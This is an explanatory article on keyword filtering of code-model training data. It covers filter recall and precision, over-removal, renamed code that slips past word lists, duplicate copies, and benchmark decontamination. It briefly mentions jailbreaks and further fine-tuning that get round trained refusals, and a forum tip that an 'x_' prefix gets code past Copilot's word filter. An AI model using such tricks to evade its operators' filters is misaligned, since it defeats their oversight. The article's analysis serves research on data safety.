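# Keyword filtering of a code model's training data and the limits of data exclusion

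## Code models, their training data and the argument for leaving a topic out

A code model is a language model trained wholly or largely on source code, which programmers use to write or edit programs. Developers sometimes want such a model to avoid one subject, the restricted topic. To do this, they may use data exclusion, which means leaving chosen material out of the training data. The simplest form is a keyword filter, which removes a file when it contains a set number of words from a list. Developers expect that a model that has never trained on the material will be unable to write it. How far that holds depends on what the model trains on and how it is trained.

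### How developers build a code model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. During training, it receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. For a file of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training reduces the sum, over every position t, of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). A term is large when the model gave the actual token a low probability, and close to zero when it gave that token a probability near 1.

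Deleting a file from the training data removes its terms from this sum, so the file no longer pushes the model towards its topic. But nothing in the sum penalises the model for writing about that topic.

Code models are usually trained on a second task as well, because programmers tend to add code between existing lines. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes how JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, cut selected documents at two random points and trained its model Mellum 2 to produce the middle from the two ends, a method known as fill-in-the-middle.

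The first and longest stage is pretraining, on a corpus too large for anyone to read, so developers have to use a program to choose what to leave out. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a public collection of source code, covers 224 million repositories (project folders) from the hosting site GitHub, in 770 programming languages. It lists 43.9 billion file entries and holds the contents of roughly 15.6 billion of them. Most of the others are binary files, oversized files, or text in which the software detected no programming language.

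Code models are trained on prose as well as source files, so a subject can appear in their data in descriptions as well as in programs. The corpus behind *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), an earlier open project, included documentation, notebooks and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program together with the discussion of them. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) collected 590.7 million issues and pull requests from GitHub and kept the 108.1 million that had drawn some activity after posting. Code models also train on general web text. In the first phase of Mellum 2's pretraining, code made up only 23% of the data, and web and general-knowledge text made up about 70%. The general part included educational documents, rewritten Wikipedia pages and machine-written encyclopedia articles. The share of code then rose to 42% and finally to 59%. Pretraining used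 some 10.6 trillion tokens in all.

Mid-training comes next, using data selected to be closer to the model's intended use. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a general model further on trillions of tokens, including about 600 billion tokens of code arranged by whole repository. They turned pull requests into exercises, each with a description of a problem, the code before the change, and the edit that solved it. They also had another of their models rewrite web pages into cleaner text and compose questions and answers from them, so some of the new model's training data was the output of an older one.

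Fine-tuning is much shorter. The model trains on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have continued the text. The Qwen team says the model already has much of the underlying knowledge by then, and that fine-tuning "reshapes" this knowledge so the model can follow instructions. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a similar division for MAI-Thinking-1, saying that the earlier stages supply broad knowledge but "do not specify how the model should behave".

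The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Training makes successful attempts more likely, so the model does not need worked solutions to copy. Code suits this method well because unit tests (small programs that check whether another program does its job) can score attempts automatically.

Developers can exclude material at every one of these stages, and they already do so for reasons unrelated to restricted topics. According to *UltraData-Code* (2026), builders of code corpora routinely screen files by licence and remove near-duplicates and generated or sensitive content. Hugging Face leaves out files under restrictive licences and lets programmers ask for their work to be removed. Microsoft AI tries to keep AI-generated text out of its pretraining data. At mid-training, the recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*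 (2026) drops repositories that contain server-side secrets, such as cloud keys, and files that contain solutions to well-known coding tests. Developers can also discard example conversations in fine-tuning and whole tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, did exclude a topic, removing material on hacking from the mid-training data and reinforcement-learning tasks of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The News International's report *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

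A topic filter is thus one more deletion step among many, and it covers only the stage at which the developer applies it. A developer that filters its pretraining files but forgets to filter its fine-tuning conversations may reintroduce the topic a few weeks later.

### Three places for a filter

The word "filter" can be confusing here because developers also filter what goes into and comes out of finished models. A training data filter determines which files the model learns from. A request filter checks what a user has typed and can block it before the model responds. An output filter checks what the model has written and can withhold it. All three may use the same list of words. GitHub, for example, has applied a word list to both requests and suggestions in its coding assistant Copilot.

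Only the filter on the training data changes what the model learns. The other two filters screen what passes between the model and the user, without changing the model's parameters. Moonshot's hosted service has a filter of the latter kind. According to Kimi's help page *Data processing & security*, the system returns an error when it detects prohibited content.

An operator can add a word to an outer filter's list the same day, or remove one when customers complain, whereas a mistake in the training data stays in the model until someone trains it again. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research by more than 100 experts, rate filters on requests and outputs as very effective against accidental harm and misuse. They add that such filters need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. An open-weight model is one whose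 parameters anyone can download, run and train further, so a person who runs one can leave the developer's outer filters off.

### Why a trained refusal may not be enough

A developer could also leave the data unfiltered and train the model after pretraining to decline requests about the topic, which is common practice. Mellum 2 was pretrained on ten trillion tokens, then fine-tuned on data that included examples of refusals and safe responses.

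The objection to relying on refusals is that the model keeps the underlying ability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, review the evidence and conclude that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a base model (the model before fine-tuning) has it. Users get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply, or by fine-tuning the model a little more. Unlearning methods try to erase an ability from a finished model, but they have tended to fail after a few steps of further training on the erased subject. When a model's weights are open, users may not need to get around refusals at all. Kojic and colleagues released Mellum 2's base version alongside the fine-tuned ones, so anyone can download the model as it was before the fine-tuning that included refusals.

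*Deep Ignorance* (2025), from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, starts from the intuition that a model with no knowledge of a subject gives little help with it, even if it never refuses a request. The group tested this on hazardous biology, with encouraging results. Moonshot had a similar motive. It planned to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and said it did not want to release any that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

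Excluding a topic from the training data is attractive because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model lacks. But the claim that a model lacks this knowledge is much stronger than the claim that it will refuse to share it, and needs a stronger argument.

### The gambling firm and its argument

Take a firm that wants its code model to write no gambling software. Before training, it deletes every file that contains "casino", "roulette", "jackpot" or "betting". It then tells its customers that the model cannot write a gambling program. Spelled out, its reasoning runs like this:

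1. The filter finds the restricted examples.
2. Without those examples, the model does not learn to produce such content.
3. What the model did not learn in training, it cannot produce in use.

Therefore the model cannot produce gambling software.

The argument is valid as long as "such content" means the same thing throughout. It is sound only if its premises are also true, and each premise is a stronger claim than it seems.

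To find the restricted examples, the filter must have 100% recall, where recall is the share of restricted material that it catches. Otherwise, the restricted material left in the data, called the coverage gap, must be too small to teach the model anything. A word list achieves full recall only if every gambling program in the corpus contains at least one of the four words in a spelling that the filter matches. The firm must run the filter over the issues, web pages, fine-tuning conversations and reinforcement-learning tasks as well as the source files. It must also decide what counts as gambling software, including whether to count a program that draws the winner of a school raffle or a statistics exercise about a roulette wheel. Whether a piece of data is harmful depends on its context, which Bengio and colleagues list among the standing difficulties of filtering.

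The premise allows the filter to remove unrelated files, and even a filter that deleted the entire corpus would satisfy it. Losing a film database because one title contains "casino" would be a drawback for the firm, but not an objection to the argument.

The claim that the model will not learn without the examples holds only if the deleted files are the only source of the ability. A roulette program needs a random draw, a table of payouts and a running balance for each player. For the claim to be true, the remaining data must lack at least one of these parts, or the model must be unable to combine them without having seen an example. The claim must also hold during reinforcement learning, where the model can arrive at a working program by trial and reward.

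The last premise is true only if nothing the model receives in use can make up for what training left out. Material that might do so includes the rules of the game pasted into a request, or a gambling library that a tool fetches from the internet. Either such material must never reach the model, or the model must be unable to use it. "Training" must also include any training that a stranger does on downloaded weights after the firm has finished its own.

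The firm's claim that the model "cannot" write gambling software follows only if the premises are completely true. A weaker claim, that the model writes such software less often or less well, would follow from premises that are only mostly true, and would be enough for some purposes.

### What "the topic" may mean

The remaining condition is that "such content" means the same thing throughout the argument. A developer who wants to remove gambling from a model may mean words, facts, skills or behaviours, and these enter a model in different ways.

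Words are the easiest to define. The firm might want the model never to output the string "jackpot", and a word list at least fits that aim, since both concern specific strings.

Facts are information the model can output. For example, a European roulette wheel has 37 pockets and pays 35 to 1 on a single number, so the house keeps on average 1/37 of the stakes, about 2.7%. A model could learn this from an encyclopedia article and still write poor code.

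Skills are things the model can do, such as drawing at random from a weighted list or settling a stake against a balance. They are not specific to gambling, since programs for raffles or survey sampling use some of them too.

A model's behaviours are what it does in a given situation. For example, a model asked for a betting site may build one, decline, or ask whether the customer has a licence. Fine-tuning strongly influences which of these it does, and two models with the same knowledge may behave quite differently.

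The distinction matters because the evidence for exclusion is stronger for some kinds of content than for others. EleutherAI found that filtering seemed to work for hazardous biology, which they measured with questions of fact, but not for toxicity, which is a manner of speaking. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that filtering appears to limit harmful abilities better when it targets a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behaviour. In gambling software, the odds and payouts are facts, but writing the program that applies them is mostly a skill, and results about facts can't be extended to skills without a separate test. The firm's argument is weakest when it shifts from a filter that matches words, to evidence about facts, to a promise to customers about what the model can build.

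## How keyword filters work and what they remove by mistake

The gambling firm's first premise is that its filter finds the restricted examples. A keyword filter takes only a few lines of code, but its results depend on what it counts and how it uses the count.

### The parts of a keyword filter

The filter counts how many times words from the developer's list occur in each file, and flags the file if the count reaches a threshold that the developer sets. The developer then deletes the flagged files or sends them to a person or a slower program for review. The gambling firm lists four words, sets the threshold to 1 and deletes flagged files without review.

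Deciding what counts as a match is also harder in code than in prose, because programmers run words together in names. A search for "roulette" as a whole word will usually miss `spinRoulette` and `roulette_table`. A search for the same letters anywhere finds both, but a short keyword such as "bet" then also matches many unrelated words, including "better", "between" and "alphabet".

Filtering by a plain count is also more likely to remove long files. If one word in 100,000 is on the list by chance, a file of 200 words has a 0.2% chance of containing a listed word, and a file of 10,000 words has a chance of about 9.5%. Something like this happened in the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a collection of English web text from 2019. Its builders deleted every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. Based on counts in the audit *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge,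 Sap and colleagues, 2021), this removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which is 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the remaining pages.

One remedy is to divide the keyword count by the length of the text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German-first language model whose developers still used the list from C4, in German and English, but removed a text only if its share of profane words passed a set level. An isolated word was therefore no longer enough to remove a whole document. However, a ratio can miss a short betting routine in a very long file, because the routine barely raises it.

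A filter's list can contain web addresses instead of words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) identified adult pages in its web corpus with UT1, a set of lists of web addresses that schools use to control internet access. UT1 also lists gambling sites, which the firm could drop from its web text. The list would do little to filter source files, since most of them come from a few hosting sites.

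A crude keyword list is more useful when the files it flags are sent for review. EleutherAI's pipeline used its list only to choose which documents a trained classifier would examine, and about 92% of the pretraining documents skipped that step. *MidTool* (2026), on training data for models that use software tools, describes a similar process for web pages, which are filtered first by keyword and address and then by a small classifier. Review can restore files that the list flagged by mistake, but it cannot find files that the list missed, because they never reach it.

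### Recall, precision and the rarity of the topic

A filter can miss restricted files, which lowers its recall, or flag unrestricted ones, which lowers its precision. Precision is the share of flagged files that are restricted. The false-alarm rate is the share of unrestricted files that it flags.

Suppose the firm has 10 million files, of which 10,000 are gambling software, and a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. The filter catches 9,000 of the gambling files and misses 1,000. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990,000 files, which is 99,900. It therefore removes 108,900 files, and its precision is 9,000 / 108,900, or about 8%, which means that about eleven of every twelve files it removes are unrelated to gambling.

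The cause is the rarity of the topic. If p is the share of files that are restricted, r the recall and a the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rp / (rp + a(1 − p)).

With p at 0.1%, there are 999 unrestricted files for every restricted one, so even a filter with a 1% false-alarm rate flags more unrestricted files than restricted ones. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the firm would have to cut that rate to about 0.09%. If gambling software made up 1% of the corpus, the original filter would already have a precision of 48%. Precision measured on one corpus is therefore a poor guide to precision on another in which the topic is more or less common.

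The threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The figures below are also invented, with the case above in the middle row.

| Threshold (listed words per file) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Caught | Missed | Wrongly deleted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 5% | 9,700 | 300 | 499,500 | 2% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| 5 | 60% | 0.05% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4,995 | 55% |

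Raising the threshold cannot increase recall, because every file with at least five listed words also has at least two. Lowering it catches more restricted files, but even a threshold of 1 misses those that contain no listed words. Only a threshold of zero would catch them, and it would delete the whole corpus.

The firm can measure precision fairly easily by having someone read a few hundred of the deleted files, of which roughly one in twelve will be gambling software. Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed files are scattered among 9.9 million others, and a reader would have to open nearly 10,000 to expect to find one. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, recommends continuing human spot checks at a low rate to track both measures as the data changes. Because missed files are so rare here, a small spot check would provide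 a good deal of information about precision but almost none about recall, which the firm's premise depends on.

Although the filter's precision is just 8%, the firm loses only about 1% of its unrestricted files. Losing a random 1% would hardly make the model worse, but every file lost here contains words from the list, so the loss is concentrated in the kinds of code and prose that use those words.

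### Word filters and malware scans in code corpora

IBM used a keyword filter of this kind on the source code used to train its Granite code models. *Granite Code Models* (Mishra, Stallone and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team compiled a dictionary of hateful, abusive and profane words and counted them in each file, including in the comments. They chose a threshold from the distribution of counts and by reading files, then dropped every file above it. IBM wanted to make the models less likely to produce such language. A word list suits that aim better than it suits the firm's, because profanity consists largely of particular words, while a gambling program is defined by what it does.

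The description of the filter gives neither the threshold nor the number of files removed, so readers cannot work out how often the filter was wrong. IBM may be better able to check for such mistakes. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, one of its data engineers says the company keeps a record of most of the data it discards.

Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) searched StarCoder2's training data for malicious code using malware signatures instead of keywords. Signatures are patterns taken from malware that analysts have already identified. They ran the antivirus program ClamAV, which compares files with these signatures, over source files, notebooks, issues and pull requests. They also added signatures from a second supplier, except those the supplier considered prone to false alarms. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

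A signature is far more specific than a word. An ordinary program may well contain the word "virus", but it is unlikely to match a pattern from a particular virus. Because signatures are so specific, they may miss new malware, or old malware that someone has rewritten. The share of malware in the corpus could therefore be much higher than the 0.009% of files that matched. The team also did not scan the documentation, Wikipedia articles or programming questions and answers in its training data.

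Keyword filters do work well for some things. Lozhkov and colleagues excluded files that a program had generated, partly by searching for five phrases such as "automatically generated". They searched only the first five lines of each file, where such notices normally appear, so this search would not remove a program that only mentioned the phrase further down. The same approach is less suited to finding gambling programs, because the people who write them have no reason to add a similar label.

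In 2025 and 2026, developers of code models mostly report routine filters for licences, duplicates and quality. The source-code filters in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, are all of this kind, and none selects files by subject. Reflection did filter sexual material and personal data out of its pretraining corpus, and it says that detection tailored to individual harms will come later. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) kept only those repositories from its own GitHub crawl that at least ten users had starred (bookmarked). *MidTool* describes a blocklist of repositories that contain test problems, which is meant to keep the answers out of the training data. Moonshot removed hacking material from later training stages, which is a rare example of a topic filter.

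In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models to see how developers removed harmful text from pretraining data. They found eight kinds of method, including word lists, and found that recent reports tend to omit the scripts and results. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* adds that no standard for screening code corpora is widely adopted. Without published results, outsiders cannot check the recall or precision of a developer's filter.

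### Copilot's word list

The best-known word list in programming is the one GitHub applied to requests and suggestions in Copilot. In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it contained 1,170 words. GitHub had stored them as hashes, codes computed from the words that do not directly reveal them. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal" as well as offensive terms. Dolan-Gavitt called the approach "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users.

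In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's forum, a user reported that Copilot stopped completing code that contained `gender` or `sex`. The user considered this a bug because GitHub had not documented it. Another user, who worked in the fashion industry, replied that age and gender were basic to the data their software handled. Elsewhere, programmers complained that Copilot would not help with names beginning with `trans_`, a common abbreviation of "transaction", although at least one reader doubted that this was still true. These individual complaints do not show how often the problem arose.

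One participant in the forum discussion suggested putting `x_` in front of a blocked word. If the filter matches whole words, this prefix gets the code past it without changing how the program behaves.

Copilot's users could see that something was wrong because the suggestions stopped, and they could complain. If the same list were used to filter training data, Copilot would be trained on less code about gender and might write it worse, but users would have little reason to suspect a word filter.

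### Why ordinary code contains restricted words

Programmers have borrowed much of their vocabulary from elsewhere. They "kill" a process to stop it, and an "orphan" is a process whose parent has ended. The "payload" of a message is the data it carries, though in security it means the harmful part of an attack. In older database code, a "slave" is a copy that follows a "master". In the web text that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested, "slave" and "married to" were among the five most frequent matches from a list of hate-speech terms.

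The gambling firm's list has the same problem. "Roulette-wheel selection" is a standard technique in genetic algorithms, which improve a set of candidate solutions over many rounds. It picks candidates at random, with better ones more likely to be chosen. "Russian roulette", in computer graphics, is a way to decide at random when to stop following a ray of light. The filter would remove code that mentions either technique, as well as a spelling checker's dictionary file, which contains "casino" because it contains most English words. If the firm tried to improve recall by adding "slot", "odds" and "stake", it would also lose calendar software, medical statistics and some cryptocurrency code.

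A higher threshold spares files that mention a listed word in passing, but not files that repeat one throughout for an innocent reason. A genetic-algorithm library may use "roulette" dozens of times. Software that blocks gambling websites for people with an addiction is likely to score even higher, because it must contain the names and terms it blocks. A keyword filter for profanity would remove the code of other profanity filters for the same reason.

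Some of these errors come from applying rules made for prose to technical text. Reflection tested a standard set of web filters, which judge pages by general features of their text, on the technical web pages it had selected for Beam. The filters would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens in each of three groups of pages (mathematics, science and code). The total was about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the unique text in Beam's pretraining data. These filters don't screen by topic, but the result suggests that developers should test any filter on code, even if it works well on ordinary web pages.

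### What over-removal costs

The collisions matter most where people work against the thing the developer wants to exclude, and security is the clearest case. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a malicious-code detector that is more sophisticated than a word list. In a test on 2,168 GitHub repositories, it flagged 1,553. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 564 as malicious, a precision of 36%. They set aside another 487 because the repositories' own descriptions said they were for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), security research or collecting malware. Most of the remaining errors were harmless tools that behave like malware, such as remote administration programs.

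The 487 were mistakes if the developer wants to exclude only code written to do harm. If it wants to exclude all attack code, whatever its purpose, many of them were correct catches, and counting them all as correct would raise the precision to 68%. About a quarter of the repositories in this test were confirmed as malicious. The share in ordinary training data is probably far lower, so the same detector would be less precise there.

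Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders need AI systems with offensive skills to anticipate attacks. They also say that data filtering does not stop attackers who control an open-weight model. Their argument is about strategy, and they do not measure what a filtered model loses. They still identify a real drawback of filtering, because code that demonstrates a weakness can help someone repair it as well as exploit it, and a word list cannot separate the two uses.

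Over-removal also affects prose, which makes up much of a code model's training data. Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 pages that the C4 word list had excluded and sorted them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The 31% is not an exact measure of the filter's precision, because the list was also meant to catch hateful and other offensive language.

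Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each page was written in. They found that the list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so individual labels may be unreliable, but the gap is wide. The filter was also more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers read 50 of the excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

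C4 is an old corpus with an unusually strict rule. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran a newer test on web pages collected in August 2024, removing individual sentences and checking which named people disappeared. The list from C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 3% for women and 1.6% for men. Part of this difference comes from the list working as intended, since pornographic actor was the occupation that it and the other harm filters most often removed among Western women. Replacing the list with a trained classifier reduced the losses but did not reliably make them even. One classifier removed 0.9% of the mentions of Western women and 0.3% of those of Western men.

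None of these studies measured the effect on a code model. The likely damage is to programs and explanations whose subject involves such words, such as medical records or a form that asks for a person's gender. A developer could reduce it by checking, before training, whether the filter has deleted material about whole fields or groups of people. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text at all, partly because hateful and lewd writing often contains none of the listed words.

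## Restricted code that contains none of the listed words

The gambling firm's first premise fails if too many gambling programs contain none of its four words. This is unlikely in prose, since an article about roulette will almost certainly name the game, but a program can play roulette without naming it.

### A roulette game without the word

The names in a program serve only to tell one thing from another, so a programmer can rename a variable throughout a file without changing how the program runs. *RepoMark* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this to help programmers find out whether a company has trained a model on their code. The programmer makes many versions of a file that differ only in the names of local variables, publishes one at random and keeps the others private. A model trained on the published version will tend to assign it a higher probability than the others. A code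 model proposes the new names, and they look natural. The renamed code had an average perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model) of 1.11, compared with 1.04 for the original.

The following Python function plays a round of European roulette:

```python
import random

def settle(balance, pick, amount):
    outcome = random.randrange(37)
    weight = 35 if outcome == pick else -1
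    return balance + weight * amount
```

The first line of the function draws a whole number from 0 to 36, one for each pocket of the wheel. If the number matches the player's pick, the weight is 35, and otherwise it is −1. The last line multiplies the weight by the amount staked and adds the result to the player's balance.

The firm's filter searches this file for "casino", "roulette", "jackpot" and "betting" and finds none of them. The count of 0 is below the threshold of 1, so the file stays in the training data. The result would be the same if the filter also searched for these words inside longer names, or if the firm added "bet", "slot", "odds" or "stake" to the list. The firm could add words that the function does contain, but "outcome", "weight" and "balance" are common words in medical trials, neural networks and accounting. The only traces of roulette are the numbers 37 and 35,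 which occur in many other files.

The filter would have caught the function if the programmer had written "European roulette" in a comment above it, even though the comment would not have changed what the program does.

A model learns less about gambling from a function like this than from a labelled one. It learns to continue code of this shape, but nothing in the file connects the code with a request for a roulette game. That connection can come from another document, such as an encyclopedia article that mentions the 37 pockets, or from the file's path (its name and the folders that contain it). Lozhkov and colleagues put the repository name and file paths in front of the code half of the time when they trained StarCoder2. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a code model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose training files each began with a comment giving the path.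 If the firm filters file contents and adds the paths later, a file at `roulette/game.py` will pass and the model will train on the word anyway. The firm can easily close this gap by filtering the paths too.

### Four types of clone

Researchers who study copied code call two similar pieces of code "clones" and usually sort clones into four types by how much the pieces differ.

| Type | What may differ | Roulette example | Can a word list catch it? |
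|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout and comments only | The same function without its comment | Yes, unless the listed word was only in the comment |
| 2 | Also names, fixed values and data types | `spin_roulette` becomes `draw` | Only if a listed word survives the renaming |
| 3 | Also some statements, which a programmer has added, removed or changed | A version that also records each round in a log | Only if a listed word remains in the unchanged or new lines |
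| 4 | Everything except what the code does | A version that looks up the result in a list of 37 payouts | Only if its programmer happened to use a listed word |

A keyword filter catches a clone of any type only if the clone contains a listed word, because the filter does not compare files with an original. Even an exact copy gets through if the original contained no listed word.

Clone detectors do compare files, and they handle the first three types much better. But the firm would need a collection of known gambling programs to compare against, and the detector would find only clones of those programs. The fourth type has no complete solution, because no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. This follows from a theorem that the logician Henry Rice published in 1953. Developers can run two programs on the same inputs and compare the results, which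 is practical for short functions but not for billions of files, many of which will not run without the rest of their project.

### Synonyms, other languages and separate files

The firm's four-word list omits "wager", "croupier", "blackjack" and "baccarat", and a blackjack or baccarat program may contain none of the listed words. The firm can add these words with few false matches, since they have few other meanings. Abbreviations are harder to filter, because a programmer may shorten "blackjack" to `bj` or "roulette" to `rlt`, and such short strings cause the same kind of false matches as "bet".

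Programmers also write names and comments in their own languages. Roulette is "ruleta" in Spanish and "ruletka" in Polish, and neither contains the English spelling. "Casino" is the same word in Spanish and French, so a firm that tests its list on Spanish or French code may overestimate how well the list works in other languages. The Russian word "казино" sounds similar, but its Cyrillic letters have different character codes from the Latin letters in "casino". Translating the list helps if the firm knows which languages its corpus contains and how programmers abbreviate in those languages.

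In larger programs, the listed words may not be in the same file as the code. Programmers often keep the text that users see in a separate file so that translators can work on it, and the code refers to an entry such as `label_12`. The filter then deletes the file that contains "Roulette" and keeps the game's code. Sometimes an unrelated filter has already deleted the text, so the topic filter finds no listed word at all. User-facing text is often stored in JSON or YAML, and Lozhkov and colleagues removed files in these formats that were longer than 512 lines because long data files tend to be repetitive.

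The obvious remedy is to delete every file in a repository if any of them contains a listed word. DeepSeek's developers already treated repositories as units for another purpose. They searched each file for statements that load other files (`import` in Python, `include` in C), placed every file after those it depends on, and joined the result into a single training example. A topic filter applied to these joined examples would catch a payout routine that a file called `roulette.py` loads. It would still miss the separate text file, because a program opens such a file as data and does not import it. Filtering whole repositories would catch both, but each false match would delete more code. For example, a whole word processor would be removed because its spelling dictionary contains "casino".

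### Copies that survive a removal

Developers of training corpora also remove code by its location, without looking at its content. Before training StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues let programmers check whether their code was in the corpus and ask for its removal. By the deadline of 20 November 2023, 91 users and organisations had asked for removal. The team deleted their 1,561 repositories, which removed 22,066 files from the source-code data.

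This removed the files in the owners' own repositories. Any copy that someone else had made in another project stayed, because that project was not on the list.

The corpus also went through a step that removes near-duplicates, but this does not ensure that an opt-out removes every copy of a file. The software grouped files that shared about 70% of their five-token sequences and kept one file from each group, preferring repositories with more stars and forks. Suppose a popular project has copied a file from an owner who opts out. If the near-duplicate step runs first, it keeps the popular project's copy and drops the owner's, so there is nothing left for the opt-out to delete. If the opt-out runs first, it deletes the owner's file, and the near-duplicate step then keeps the copy because it no longer has a duplicate. The file disappears completely only if nobody else had a copy, or if the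 near-duplicate step ran first and kept the owner's version.

Copying on this scale is normal. In *DéjàVu*, Lopes and colleagues (2017) examined 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding forks (copies of whole projects that GitHub records as copies). The projects held about 428 million files in four groups of programming languages. Of these, 85 million were distinct, so roughly four files in five were exact copies of another. *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (Máj, 2023), a thesis by one of the study's authors, reports that 60% of Java files were distinct, compared with 29% in Python, 27% in C and C++, and 6% in JavaScript.

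Much of this duplication came from JavaScript projects that stored a full set of downloaded libraries next to their own code, rather than from programmers copying each other's work by hand. Only 6% of JavaScript projects did this, but those libraries made up almost 70% of all JavaScript files. Máj reports that 89% of the remaining JavaScript files were still copies. Since popular libraries account for so many of the duplicates, an obscure program whose owner opts out probably has far fewer copies than the averages suggest.

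Copied files are also common in newer corpora. When Lozhkov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a collection of Python notebooks on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, they discarded 78% of the notebooks and kept 580,000. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) compared the corpus behind StarCoder2 with an archive of more than 26 billion file versions to find where files had first appeared. They found that the corpus sometimes named the wrong project as a file's origin, because the file was a copy, and therefore included code under licences its builders had meant to exclude. They also found that 17% of the file versions in the corpus had newer versions elsewhere. Even the smaller, deduplicated edition contained code with 6,947 publicly catalogued security flaws. When a programmer fixes or withdraws a file in one repository, copies in other repositories do not change.

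A keyword filter checks a file's contents, so it catches either all exact copies of a file or none, wherever they are. If it misses a program that 50 projects have copied, the program may appear in the training data 50 times unless the firm also removes duplicates.

### Deleting test questions as a measured parallel

Few developers have published the recall of a topic filter on code, but they have good measurements for a similar task called decontamination. Training on the fixed set of test questions in a benchmark inflates a model's score, so developers search the training data for those questions and delete the ones they find. This is easier than removing a topic in one respect, because the developer has a complete list of what to remove.

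The usual method looks for shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Guo and colleagues deleted any code that shared a run of ten with the test data. For test items of three to nine tokens, they deleted only exact matches. This method works well on literal copies but is easy to defeat, because changing one token in every ten leaves no run of ten intact, and renaming a few variables is often enough to do that.

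In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, a widely used benchmark, changing the names, coding style and implementation but not what the programs did. They also translated the solutions from Python into five other programming languages. A 10-gram search had a perfect F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the original items, but scored zero on the reworded Python items and on the C and JavaScript translations.

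That result was partly built in, because the team's procedure for making reworded items rejects any that the detector still recognises and tries again. The zero shows that rewordings which escape the search are easy to produce, but it does not measure how often programmers write them by accident.

More importantly, training a model on items reworded in the same programming language produced most of the improvement that training on the originals did. The 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, a code model from Meta, solved 36.0% of the HumanEval problems before the extra training and 81.1% after training on the reworded Python versions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved 67.0%. CodeLlama solved all of the problems after training on the originals, but only 48.2% after training on the C translations.

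Yang and colleagues also looked for reworded HumanEval problems already present in existing datasets, using similarity search to find candidates and GPT-4 to judge them. They found counterparts of 31 of the 164 problems in a sample of The Stack, an earlier corpus of source code, and of 21 in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises written by an OpenAI model. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, and its solution uses Python's built-in `sum` function. The CodeAlpaca version has a different name and adds the numbers in a loop, which makes it a clone of the fourth type.

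More recent work suggests that such counterparts are very common. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data. They found at least one training example with the same content for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks, and for 76% of the problems from the competition site CodeForces.

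The team then applied published decontamination methods to the pairs it had found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs or 0.3% of the MBPP pairs, and all the methods together removed about 11% and 0.6%. One method, a clone detector designed to work despite renaming, caught only 0.2% of the MBPP pairs.

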